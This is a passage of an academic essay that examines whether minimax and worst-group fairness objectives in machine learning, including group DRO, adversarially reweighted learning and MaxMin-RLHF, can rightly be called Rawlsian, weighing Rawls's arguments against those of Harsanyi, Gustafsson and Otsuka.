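A companion paper, *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2020), describes minimax fairness as "commonly known as Rawlsian max-min fairness" and cites Rawls for the approach. For known groups, the rule is essentially the same as before, and the argument for it is still that it avoids needless harm. This is a clear case of the modest position, because the researchers had already argued for the rule without calling it Rawlsian.

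The rest of that paper is about groups that nobody has identified, and it contains a result about the formula that readers would not expect from Rawls. If the developer wants to protect every possible group above a certain size, and that size is too small, the best classifier under the minimax rule ignores its input and gives all labels equal probability. With two labels, where the less likely label has a probability of 0.1 for every input, the critical size is 20 percent of the population. A group of that size can contain all the cases with the unlikely label and an equal number of the others, so for this group a coin toss is as good as any prediction.

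Statisticians and robustness researchers use the same formula for other purposes. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, treats group DRO and minimax group fairness as applications of one maximin model. In his demonstration on yeast colonies, the "group" for which the model does worst is a growth medium. In their abstract, Sagawa and colleagues present group DRO as a remedy for poor generalization and don't mention justice. They report gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on one language task and two image tasks.

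All this supports the modest position, since the formula has uses and defenses that have nothing to do with Rawls. But later writers do not always distinguish the formula from the theory. Cousins writes that "Rawlsian theory has been applied to fair machine learning" under the name of minimax fair learning, and cites Diana and colleagues as an example. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, also cites them among papers through which Rawls's framework has entered computer science. Readers who follow these citations will expect an application of Rawls but find a comparison with equal-error methods.

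### "Rawlsian" as the name of a goal

The name is much more prominent in Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. They write that they "follow the Rawlsian principle of Max-Min welfare for distributive justice" and title their first definition "Rawlsian Max-Min Fairness". This definition is the worst-group objective with utility in place of loss. They assume that a correct prediction increases utility for the example being predicted, so any standard accuracy measure can stand in for utility.

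Like Hashimoto and colleagues, they want to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary sees each case's features and correct label and looks for regions where the learner makes many mistakes. It produces a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ cases, and the case's weight in training is

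$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The 1 ensures that no case drops out. It also means that the learner's objective, divided by $n$, splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The first term of the sum is the average loss, as in ERM. The second is an average that gives more weight to the regions the adversary chooses. So ARL does not minimize the largest group loss, and half of the total weight goes to the ordinary utilitarian average. "Rawlsian" describes the standard Lahoti and colleagues use to judge the result.

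That standard is the AUC of the worst group. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared ARL with ERM and with two versions of DRO, one tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend and one tuned for overall AUC. The table gives the lowest AUC of any protected group, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set | ERM | DRO | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
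|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (repeat offenses) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL improved the worst group's AUC by 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, and lowered it by 1.6 on COMPAS. The original form of DRO, which Hashimoto and colleagues had called a direct instantiation of Rawls's theory, did worse for the worst-off group than ERM on all three. (Lahoti and colleagues suspect that on COMPAS it concentrated on wrongly labeled cases.)

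Two methods that use group labels also beat ARL by its own standard. A method designed to narrow the gap between groups reached 0.805 on LSAC, and weighting each case by the inverse of its group's share reached 0.679 on COMPAS. The best method for the Rawlsian goal therefore depends on the data, and a developer who accepts that goal has no general reason to prefer the method with the Rawlsian motivation.

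The paper does fairly well on the replacement test. Its main argument for maximin over parity is the usual objection to leveling down, which Lahoti and colleagues apply to healthcare and face recognition. That argument works equally well without Rawls. But the phrase "principle for distributive justice" also suggests that a respected theory of justice supports the goal, and the paper contains no argument for that.

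### Papers that rely on Rawls for their reasons

In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), Shah, Gupta and colleagues ask what makes any fairness objective well founded and answer with two principles from Rawls's work, so they use his name as more than a label. They define a "Rawls classifier", which minimizes the highest error rate among groups of people with the same protected attribute and the same correct label. They explicitly describe their objective as "a prioritarian objective based only on the Pareto-efficiency and the least-difference principles", which leaves out the basic liberties and the ordering of the principles.

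The word "prioritarian" is a little confusing here. In moral philosophy it usually means that benefits to the worse off count for more, while benefits to others still count for something. Cousins uses it this way, for views between the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes, whereas the Rawls classifier is at the egalitarian extreme.

A bigger problem is that the two principles do not lead to the Rawls classifier. One is Pareto efficiency, which Martinez and colleagues also impose. The other, the least-difference principle, permits an inequality if reducing it would either hurt someone else or fail to help the worst off. Model 1, the ERM choice, has a loss of 0.05 for A and 0.40 for B, and it satisfies both principles. It is Pareto-efficient because both other models are worse for A, and it satisfies the least-difference principle because moving to Model 2 would reduce the inequality but hurt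 A.

The same reasoning covers any Pareto-efficient model, since every change that helps one group hurts another. Shah and colleagues cite results in social choice theory that the two principles together imply maximin, but the principles as they word them do not imply it. They need a principle on which B's gain outweighs A's loss, which Rawls has, and it is the part that requires the most argument.

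The paper does borrow more than the maximin formula from Rawls's theory when it describes the Rawls classifier as "in the spirit of fair equality of opportunity", because the classifier applies one threshold to everybody's score. But the score combines estimates of how likely a person with given features is to belong to each group. Rawls's principle is about people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it, and nothing in the score represents either.

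Rigobon is more careful. He writes that "a Rawlsian designer will measure 'good' through the outcomes of a population's least advantaged", and takes the designer's problem to be minimizing the largest individual loss. He describes the worst-group objective as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because it averages the losses in each group. He calls his account of Rawls "greatly simplified" and says that Rawls would first require basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He assumes for the sake of the paper that both are in place, but adds that inequalities in society suggest they may not be.

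His own proposal is a family of objectives between the two theories:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\exp(\lambda\,\ell(\theta; z_1)) + \dots + \exp(\lambda\,\ell(\theta; z_n))}{n}$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this objective is nearly the average loss, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. In the earlier example, if B makes up 10 percent of users and everyone in a group has the same loss, a developer using this objective picks Model 1 when $\lambda$ is below about 3.5 and Model 2 when it is above that. Rigobon interprets this family of objectives as a relaxed version of choice behind the veil of ignorance, with $\lambda$ as the chooser's aversion to risk.

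Cousins also starts from the original position and turns it into a game. A "Dæmon" designs a world, and an "Angel" who wants to punish the Dæmon then decides which inhabitant the Dæmon will become. The Angel always picks the worst position, so the Dæmon's best strategy is to make the worst position as good as possible.

Cousins then limits the Angel to a restricted set of lotteries over positions, which gives the Dæmon's problem the same form as group DRO with a smaller uncertainty set. If the Angel can assign the Dæmon to B with a probability of at most 15 percent, the Dæmon chooses Model 1, as the developer did under the same limit. If the Angel must use the population shares, the Dæmon uses the utilitarian average. The Dæmon is equally ignorant of its future position in each game, so the Angel's unrestricted choice, rather than the Dæmon's ignorance, leads to maximin.

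Replacing "Rawlsian" with "maximin" in these two papers would leave the formulas unchanged but would require removing the thought experiment behind them. Rigobon and Cousins are arguing for a welfare reading of Rawls, so they cannot reply that the word is only a name.

### The same name for a different principle

Some researchers use "Rawlsian" for a rule that involves no minimum. Two years before Hashimoto and colleagues' paper, Joseph and colleagues (2016) applied it to a rule for sequential decisions that formalizes fair equality of opportunity. Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, do something similar for decisions such as college admissions. They write that their system satisfies "the Rawlsian principle of fair equality of opportunity".

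In the main example, an applicant's talent and family background affect test scores, scores and background affect admission to a prestigious college, and college and background affect the chance of a good job. RAWLSNET adjusts the admission probabilities to make getting a good job statistically independent of background among equally talented people, or as close to independent as possible. It does this by giving applicants from poorer families an advantage in admissions that offsets their disadvantages elsewhere.

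This condition can conflict with maximin. It is a form of parity, so a society where everyone's chances are equally poor can satisfy it. Maximin would accept unequal chances if they made the people with the lowest chance better off.

Liu and colleagues have at least as good a claim to the name "Rawlsian" as anyone in the minimax literature, because Rawls puts fair equality of opportunity ahead of the difference principle. In practice, this counts against the modest position, because a technical name is useful only if readers know what it stands for, and "Rawlsian fairness" in the title of a machine-learning paper could mean either principle. "Maximin" is shorter and doesn't have this ambiguity.

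### The egalitarian label in language-model training

Language model researchers also use the formula, under another of its names from economics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. If people disagree, a single reward model blends their preferences, which can disadvantage a minority.

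*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a separate reward model for each group and an objective that maximizes the lowest expected reward of any group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The paper cites the "Egalitarian rule in social choice theory", which it attributes to Sen, as its motivation. It does not argue that this rule is better than other ways of combining preferences, and it describes the proposal in a heading as "One Possibility".

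Later papers have kept the label. *MPO* (2025), which introduces a way to combine models trained on different preferences that takes less compute, describes MaxMin-RLHF as an egalitarian strategy and cites Sen for it. It also refers to the "worst-performing reward dimension" rather than to groups of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among methods that make the rule for combining preferences "more explicit", and warns that some links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice. Both papers treat maximin as one of several rules a developer could choose, as the modest position requires.

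The difficulties that came with the economists' version of the rule remain even if we drop Rawls's name. Finding the lowest utility requires comparing utility levels between people. Reward models, as usually trained, don't support such comparisons, because only the difference between the rewards of two responses affects the predicted choice. Suppose one policy gives group A a reward of 3 and group B a reward of 1, and a second policy gives both groups 2. Maximin selects the second. If we add 5 to all of B's rewards, the reward model predicts B's choices exactly as well as before, but the minimum is now 3 under the first policy and 2 under the second, so maximin selects the first.

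A developer can fix the zero point by convention, but that convention then partly determines who counts as worst off. Rawls's primary goods avoid much of this problem, because incomes and legal rights can be compared without measuring how satisfied people are with them.

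## Whether Rawls's arguments carry over to training

A developer who means "Rawlsian" as a claim about justice needs one of Rawls's reasons as well as his formula. Rawls gave several reasons over three decades, some about how to choose with very little information and others about what people who do well can fairly ask of people who do badly. These reasons depend on different facts, so a developer may be able to use some but not others.

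### One formula and three ways to read it

Group DRO is equivalent to the worst-group objective because

$$\sup_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_k q_k R_k(\theta) \;=\; \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of all ways to divide a total weight of 1 among the groups. A statistician reads $q_k$ as group $k$'s share of the cases the model will be used on after release. She doesn't know the shares, so she prepares for the worst ones. A party behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can read $q_k$ as his chance of being in group $k$. He doesn't know that chance either, and if he is as cautious as the statistician, he arrives at the same formula.

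The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind a veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. *Original position arguments*, by De Coninck and Van De Putte, points out that William Vickrey had proposed much the same in 1945. The chance of being in group $k$ is then its population share $p_k$, and the objective becomes the average loss, $\sum_k p_k R_k(\theta)$. So there is a veil-of-ignorance argument for ERM too.

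The identity shows that people with different problems can do the same calculation, but new facts can affect their preferences differently. If the statistician learned that the shares would stay at 90 and 10 percent permanently, she would no longer have a reason to prefer Model 2, but someone who prefers it because Model 1 is unfair to B would still have that reason.

### Rawls's warning about the name

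In section 13 of the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explains why he avoided calling the difference principle the maximin criterion. He thought it "undesirable to use the same name for two things that are so distinct", because the maximin criterion is a rule for choice under great uncertainty and the difference principle is a principle of justice. He also feared the name would suggest an argument from very high risk aversion, when many considerations in favor of the principle have nothing to do with risk.

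Rawls did not always avoid the word "maximin" for the principle of justice. He used it in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), an article for economists. But he insisted there too that the "maximin equity criterion" and the maximin rule are very different things, and he promised reasons for the criterion completely independent of the rule.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) descends from the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst outcome across the possible circumstances. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson 2018) takes its definition of the rule from Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In DRO, the options are models and the possible circumstances are the distributions in the uncertainty set. Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to be better or worse off than anyone else, so DRO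 can also be used on data about yeast colonies.

Readers who equate Rawls's principles with the maximin rule have some excuse. Rawls himself suggested, as a heuristic, thinking of the principles as the maximin solution to the problem of social justice, because a person would choose them for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place". He added that the parties choosing the principles do not believe in any such enemy, since they should not reason from false premises. He claimed that their situation happens to be one of the unusual ones in which the maximin rule is sensible.

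### When the maximin rule is reasonable

Rawls illustrates the rule with a small table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The person choosing doesn't know which of three circumstances will occur.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | −5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision, because its worst result is a loss of $500. If the circumstances are equally likely, though, that decision brings in $300 on average and either of the others about $433. Rawls says plainly that maximin is not a suitable guide in general. He borrows from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make it plausible, and thinks they work best together:

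- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about gains above the minimum that the maximin option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions to a very high degree. The parties have no basis for estimating what their society is like or what their place in it will be. The two principles guarantee them equal liberties and a decent share of other goods, and the parties don't want to gamble with those liberties for more wealth. A utilitarian principle might sometimes permit serious violations of liberty for greater total benefits.

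These conditions apply to any choice, so a developer can check them without accepting anything else in Rawls. Autocomplete, for example, meets them poorly because the operator has usage records, a bad suggestion wastes a few of the user's keystrokes, and the operator can replace the model next month if it turns out to be a mistake.

Lending is a less clear case. A refusal can cost someone a home or a business, which some people would find very hard to accept. But lenders have repayment records and their business depends on estimating the chance of default, although these estimates can fail badly in a recession, so lenders sometimes really don't know the probabilities. Borrowers also care about more than a guaranteed minimum, because a lower interest rate makes a difference for years. And a mistaken approval can ruin a borrower too, so it may not be obvious which model avoids the intolerable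 outcome.

The maximin rule is attractive in Rawls's case partly because the cautious option guarantees something satisfactory. Medical triage models generally can't offer that, even though the stakes are very high. In the intensive-care experiment of Martinez and colleagues, the minimax method still made wrong predictions for more than a quarter of the worst-served group, and it lowered average accuracy by about 13 percentage points. If doctors used such predictions to decide whom to treat, the extra mistakes could also be fatal, so patients would have a great deal to gain above the minimum. High stakes are a good reason for caution, but they don't by themselves justify ignoring everyone except the worst-served group.

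A developer who imitates the veil cannot refuse to use all probabilities, because a group risk is an expected loss and without probabilities there would be nothing to minimize. Gustafsson reads Rawls as excluding only the parties' chances of being this or that person, and as leaving in place the objective risks that people face in society. On that reading, the developer may use the error rates within each group but must ignore the groups' sizes, which yields the worst-group objective. But it is hard to see what ignoring the sizes achieves, because a developer who knows that group B is 10 percent of users, but not whether he belongs to it, is already unable to favor himself.

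### Tiny gains for the worst off

Rawls discusses a familiar difficulty with maximin that is harder for developers than for him. Suppose one option pays either 0 or $n$, and another pays either $1/n$ or 1. For $n = 100$, that is 0 or 100 against 0.01 or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, which becomes absurd as $n$ grows. The same objection to the difference principle is that a billion dollars for the better off could depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny.

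Rawls replies that such choices do not come up, because institutions limit how a society can distribute goods among people. Where liberties are equal and education and careers are open to all, large inequalities tend to shrink. He also expects that in a just society, whatever helps the lowest position will usually help the positions in between.

A developer can't give this reply, because training does shift loss between groups through small adjustments to the groups' weights. A routine search over settings could well produce the model described earlier, which nearly doubles A's loss to lower B's by 0.001. Training also has no counterpart to open careers or widespread education. The objection that Rawls could set aside as abstract is therefore a practical objection to the worst-group objective.

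### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi attacked the use of maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one of his examples, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of that option is death, maximin requires him to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought that a rational person would weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and that behind a veil of ignorance this means maximizing average utility.

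He had a medical example as well. Two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi objected that the difference principle would give the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off either way. (Rawls could answer that his principle governs institutions and not doses, an answer that is obviously less help to somebody training a triage model.)

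Rawls's main defense is that the parties should not assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. That assumption rests on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Rawls thinks the parties should not rely on this principle for a fundamental choice they will have to justify to others, including their descendants. Philosophers still disagree about this. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that Lara Buchak's recent version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, considers the assumption reasonable and thinks Rawls had no good ground to reject it.

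However that debate ends, it gives little help to a developer, who can calculate the probabilities from a count of users instead of assuming them. If 10 percent of users belong to B, a randomly chosen user has a 10 percent chance of belonging to B. Harsanyi's argument is therefore stronger against the worst-group objective than against Rawls. The exception is a developer who has real doubts about the future mix of users, but those doubts justify an uncertainty set only wide enough to cover the mixes the developer considers plausible.

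People who dislike gambling need not go all the way to maximin either. Hoda Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, imagine a risk-averse person who has an equal chance of being anyone subject to an algorithm's decisions. They give each person $i$ a benefit $b_i$ and measure welfare by

$$W = \sum_i b_i^{\,\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

A lower $\alpha$ means more risk aversion, because further gains to someone who already benefits a lot count for less. The developer trains the model for accuracy while keeping this welfare above some level.

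Heidari and colleagues appeal to the same thought experiment as the minimax papers, but their rule is far from maximin and can still leave B with eight times A's loss. If a person's benefit is 1 minus their loss and the chooser maximizes only $W$, Model 1 beats Model 2 for every $\alpha$ in the permitted range when B is 10 percent of users. Model 2 wins when B's share is above about 18 percent with $\alpha = 0.5$, and above about 16 percent at the most cautious end of the range, compared with 20 percent under the plain average.

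### Rejecting the principle without an equal chance

Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if Rawls is right to deny them probabilities about who they are. In his simplest case, society must choose between two basic structures. The first is a gamble with equal chances of giving Alice a well-being of 5 and Bob 1, or the reverse. The second gives both 2 for certain. The difference principle, applied to final outcomes, recommends the second, because somebody always ends up with 1 under the gamble. But Alice and Bob each have an expected well-being of 3 under the gamble, so both would prefer it, and the parties can work this out without knowing whether they are Alice or Bob.

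Something similar can happen in training. Suppose one procedure gives one of two groups a loss of 0.10 and the other 0.30, and its random starting point makes each group equally likely to get the lower loss. A second procedure gives both groups a loss of 0.25. A developer who judges finished models by their largest group loss uses the second, even though before training every user expects a lower loss, 0.20, from the first.

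Rawls preferred to apply his principle to people's expectations. Gustafsson objects to this version with a two-stage case. At the start, Alice and Bob can have 4 each for certain, or accept a gamble that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each expects 5 from the gamble, so the principle recommends it. Once chance has settled who gets what, society can switch to an arrangement that gives them 3 each. The principle now recommends switching, since 3 is more than 1, and both end up with less than the 4 they could have had. If they foresee this, they take the 4 at the start. Either way, they do worse in expectation than people who accept the gamble and keep to it. Developers who retrain their models whenever a group falls behind face choices with a similar structure.

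Replies to Gustafsson dispute what his cases prove. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* (Motchoulski and Smolenski 2019) argues that he assumes that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favor of utilitarianism. It also argues that his models leave out the fairness constraints of the original position, where claims of impartiality come before claims of rationality. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) argues that his few "contrived examples" do not establish his conclusion.

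If Motchoulski and Smolenski are right, the original position leads to the difference principle because of its fairness constraints, so a developer who cites only prudence under uncertainty has left out something the argument depends on. If Gustafsson is right, the original position does not lead to the difference principle, so the developer cannot use it to justify the objective.

### An experiment with a veil

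In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested which principle real people choose for an AI assistant that helps a group whose members have unequal positions. They ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants and real money at stake. In the game version, four players harvested wood, and some had fields with far fewer trees than others. The assistant could follow a principle that raised the group's total harvest, mainly by helping on the dense fields, or one that gave priority to the worst-off players. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and others did not.

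Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose the principle that favored the worst off. Neither attitudes to risk nor political preferences adequately explained the difference. Participants behind the veil also more often gave fairness as their reason, unprompted. They were more likely to keep their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and could gain by changing it.

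This is decent evidence for Rawls's claim that people behind a veil can favor the worst off for reasons other than fear. It is weaker evidence for the worst-group objective, because participants had only two principles to choose from, and giving priority to the worst off is compatible with many rules that also count gains to others. The comparison group included people who knew they were well placed and so had a selfish reason to prefer the larger total, and part of the effect may come from the veil removing that reason. The popularity of a principle also doesn't show that it is correct.

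### Reciprocity

Rawls came to rely less on the maximin rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he conceded in the *Restatement* that the rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. The problem is a rival principle, restricted utility, which maximizes average utility once everyone has the basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate social minimum. With those guarantees, the alternative to the difference principle no longer involves intolerable outcomes, even for the people at the bottom.

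Restricted utility has an obvious counterpart in training, which is to minimize average loss under a ceiling $c$ for every group:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_k p_k R_k(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(\theta) \le c \;\text{ for every } k$$

Suppose the developer can also get a model with a loss of 0.05 for A and 0.24 for B, and everyone agrees that a loss of 0.25 is tolerable. Minimizing average loss with a ceiling of 0.25 on each group's loss selects this compromise model, because its average loss is 0.069 and Model 2's is 0.11. The worst-group objective still selects Model 2. To defend that choice, the developer has to explain why reducing B's loss by 0.04 matters more than reducing A's by 0.05, even though A has nine times as many members. The developer can't appeal to the risk of disaster, because B's loss is tolerable under either model.

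Rawls's explanation is reciprocity, which in his strong sense means that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. In the *Restatement* he imagines a society that starts from equal shares and allows inequalities as long as everybody gains. The society stops at the point where the more advantaged could gain more only if the less advantaged lost. When the more advantaged publicly affirm a principle that sets this limit, they show the others that they accept fair terms, which is one reason publicity matters to Rawls.

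Otsuka objects that the stopping point depends on the order in which one considers the options. The four economies from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate this. Everyone has 10,000 in Economy A. Moving from A to C benefits all three groups, and moving on to D would hurt the poorest, so reciprocity seems to favor C. But moving straight from A to D also benefits all three groups, and moving on to C would then hurt the middle and the richest. Requiring that everyone gain compared with equality therefore permits both C and D. The compromise model is in the same position as Economy D, since both groups do better under it than under the equal losses of Model 3.

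Otsuka thinks Rawls has a better argument, which compares people's claims in pairs. On this argument, it is hard to justify making the better off even better off at a cost to people who would be worse off than them anyway. Otsuka uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a family with two children deciding where to live.

| Choice | Healthy child | Disabled child |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 20 | 10 |
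| Move to the suburb | 25 | 6 |

The suburb has the higher total, but the disabled child has the stronger claim, so Otsuka favors the city. He then changes the case to one child with an even chance of being healthy or disabled. The expected values are 15 for the city and 15.5 for the suburb, and the suburb is now the right choice because nobody gives anything up for somebody else. He objects that veil arguments assuming an equal chance treat the first case as if it were the second.

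Of the reasons considered so far, this one carries over to training most easily. It doesn't require ignorance, fear of disaster or a hypothetical contract, and a speaker of a minority dialect could ask a developer the question in almost the same words. It also distinguishes between uses of the worst-group objective that share a formula. When the groups are different people who stay in their groups, the choice resembles the one with two children. In the Seoul bicycle data of Diana and colleagues, the groups are seasons and the same riders may use the service in all of them, so the choice is closer to the one with one child, and averaging over the year makes sense.

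But the argument doesn't justify the worst-group objective as it stands. Otsuka thinks it matters whether particular people are worse off than they could have been, and "the worst off" can refer to different people under different arrangements. He compares two changes from a situation in which Ann has $75,000 and Ben has $40,000. In the first, Ann rises to $100,000 and Ben to $50,000. In the second, Ann falls to $50,000 and Ben rises to $100,000. Both raise the lowest income to $50,000, but only the second makes one person worse off for another's gain. Rawls deliberately defined the least advantaged as whoever is worst off under a given scheme, so he can't draw this distinction. Otsuka argues that a defense of the difference principle has to draw it, and that a defense that does so succeeds.

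The worst-group objective follows Rawls here. Model 2 has losses of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. The objective gives the same score to a replacement with losses of 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B as to one with losses of 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. Users in A would have an understandable complaint about the second replacement, which raises their loss, but none about the first.

### Stability for the right reasons

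Hashimoto and colleagues took their idea of stability from the *Restatement*, where Rawls uses it in a fairly demanding sense. He distinguished a society that is stable for the right reasons, because citizens affirm its institutions out of their sense of justice, from a modus vivendi, which people put up with because it suits them or because they see no alternative. He worried that under restricted utility the worst off, knowing that society had neglected their interests so that others could prosper, would become resentful and withdraw from public life. Such a society might last a long time, but Rawls would not consider it stable for the right reasons.

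Users who stay with a speech recognizer because it makes few errors have not endorsed a principle of justice, and they may not know that the developer followed one. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the fraction of a group that stays depends only on that group's own loss. A user in group B with a loss of 0.20 is therefore equally likely to stay whether group A's loss is 0.10 or 0.01, and whatever rule the developer used. Rawls's idea of reciprocity concerns how the others are doing and on what terms, both of which the model omits.

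In the earlier example where B makes up 25 percent of users, the ERM developer and the worst-group developer both start with Model 2, and only the ERM developer later abandons it. People who cared about the terms of the arrangement would want to know which developer they were dealing with, but in the retention model the difference doesn't affect users until their losses go up. The autocomplete survey has the same limitation, because agreeing to use a tool again is different from accepting a rule for distributing its mistakes.

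A developer could test the Rawlsian claim by publishing the objective and each group's loss, then asking users whether they accept the terms. Group A's answers would be at least as interesting as group B's. In the simple version of the retention model, 10 percent of A's users leave each round under Model 2, compared with 5 percent under Model 1, so protecting B makes A's participation less stable. Rawls expected the more advantaged to support the difference principle because they regard it as fair, even though another principle would give them more. Hashimoto and colleagues' account of why users stay does not include this kind of motive.

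## Whether a principle for institutions applies to a single model

Rawls meant all of these reasons to apply to a society's main institutions. A developer who uses one of them to choose between speech recognizers is applying it to something much smaller, and Rawls warned more than once that his principles might not hold at a smaller scale. If he was right, a developer could accept all of *A Theory of Justice* and still have no Rawlsian reason to prefer Model 2.

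### The limits Rawls set

Early in the book, Rawls says there is no reason to assume in advance that principles suited to the basic structure will suit everything else, and that they may not work for private associations or less comprehensive groups. In a late essay, he says a church need not elect its bishops, and the benefits attached to its offices need not satisfy any principle of distribution, "certainly not the difference principle".

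Rawls addresses this most directly in his 1974 article for economists, where he calls the maximin criterion "a macro, not a micro principle". He did not intend it to determine how a doctor should treat patients or how a university should treat students. Both exclusions are awkward for the machine-learning literature, which uses hospital records and law school admissions as test cases.

Over a generation, a long series of honest bargains can leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. No single employer or buyer causes this or could prevent it, so Rawls makes institutions such as taxation and public education responsible for preventing it. Individuals and associations can then follow simpler rules, such as keeping contracts and not committing fraud, and otherwise pursue their own aims. A homeowner who hires a plumber doesn't have to work out how the price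 will affect the least advantaged.

People also can't avoid the basic structure. They are born into it, and it shapes their ambitions before they are old enough to object. Some services are much easier to avoid than others. Someone who dislikes a phone keyboard can easily replace it, but someone who lives on disability payments can't switch to another benefits agency. So this reason for restricting the principle to the basic structure may exclude some models and not others.

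### Accuracy as a stock to divide

In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also distinguishes his subject from what he calls allocative justice. Allocative justice concerns cases where somebody has a given stock of goods to divide among particular people whose desires and needs are known. These people did not produce the goods and do not cooperate with one another, so none of them has a prior claim. Rawls thinks it is natural in such cases to divide the goods according to needs and desires, or even to maximize total satisfaction. He says that this approach, suitably generalized, leads to classical utilitarianism.

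Hashimoto and colleagues describe accuracy as a resource to allocate. Taken literally, this puts their problem in the category that Rawls set aside, where he found utilitarian reasoning natural. The description therefore fits a defense of ERM at least as well as a defense of the worst-group objective.

"A stock of goods" may be a poor description of a speech recognizer. Hashimoto and colleagues say that users help make the recognizer accurate by supplying its training data, which makes the service look more like a joint venture. But people join it voluntarily and can leave, so it is closer to the churches Rawls discusses than to his basic structure.

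Another argument against comparing a model to an allocation is based on what the model does over time. *Transparency as design publicity* points out that Rawls justifies institutions by the outcomes they tend to produce, not by each decision taken under them. An algorithm's design goals can then serve as principles of justice. Its measured performance shows whether it meets those goals, and if it does, applying it consistently to individual cases is like administering a just institution impartially.

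A lending model that decides a million applications is effectively a general rule, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model merely hands out goods one at a time. But plenty of general rules, such as a church's pay scale, fall outside the basic structure, so the reply doesn't settle whether the difference principle is the right standard for the lending model.

### The objection in machine learning

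Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, argues that researchers who appeal to principles for the basic structure of society have failed to ground their worries in principles designed for individual actions. His examples are predictive policing and the prediction of repeat offenses, where the complaint is about specific injustices to specific communities, such as higher incarceration rates for African Americans. He leaves open whether and when principles for institutions can justify a fairness metric.

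Michelson's argument is stronger against a music recommender or a photo classifier than against those examples. Prindle Institute (2026), in a discussion of whether algorithms can be fair at all, lists an independent judiciary as part of what Rawls counted as the basic structure. A model that helps a judge decide on bail is at least close to being part of that structure.

Some writers have responded by changing their vocabulary. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes the difference principle as maxmin applied in a particular context under specific conditions, and uses "maxmin" in all other contexts. This keeps the formula without claiming Rawls's authority for it, so the formula needs some other argument.

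An AI proposal can concern a whole society, as Rawls's theory does, and still depart from it. Hutan Ashrafian has proposed that an AI agent built on Rawls's ethics could write a society's social contract. But for Rawls, the terms of cooperation have to come from an agreement among the people who will live under them. A contract that a machine writes for them does not come from such an agreement, however well it treats the least advantaged.

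### Models inside public institutions

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Rawls's restriction to the basic structure and argues that some AI systems fall within that structure. He claims that the basic structure consists of institutions in which people and technology work together, and that AI is now part of how several of them operate. Courts use risk scores for bail and parole. Public agencies use algorithms to decide who gets welfare payments or public housing, and which families child services will contact. Banks use algorithms for loans, mortgages and insurance.

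He finds two grounds in Rawls for applying principles of justice to a practice, and argues that these systems meet both:

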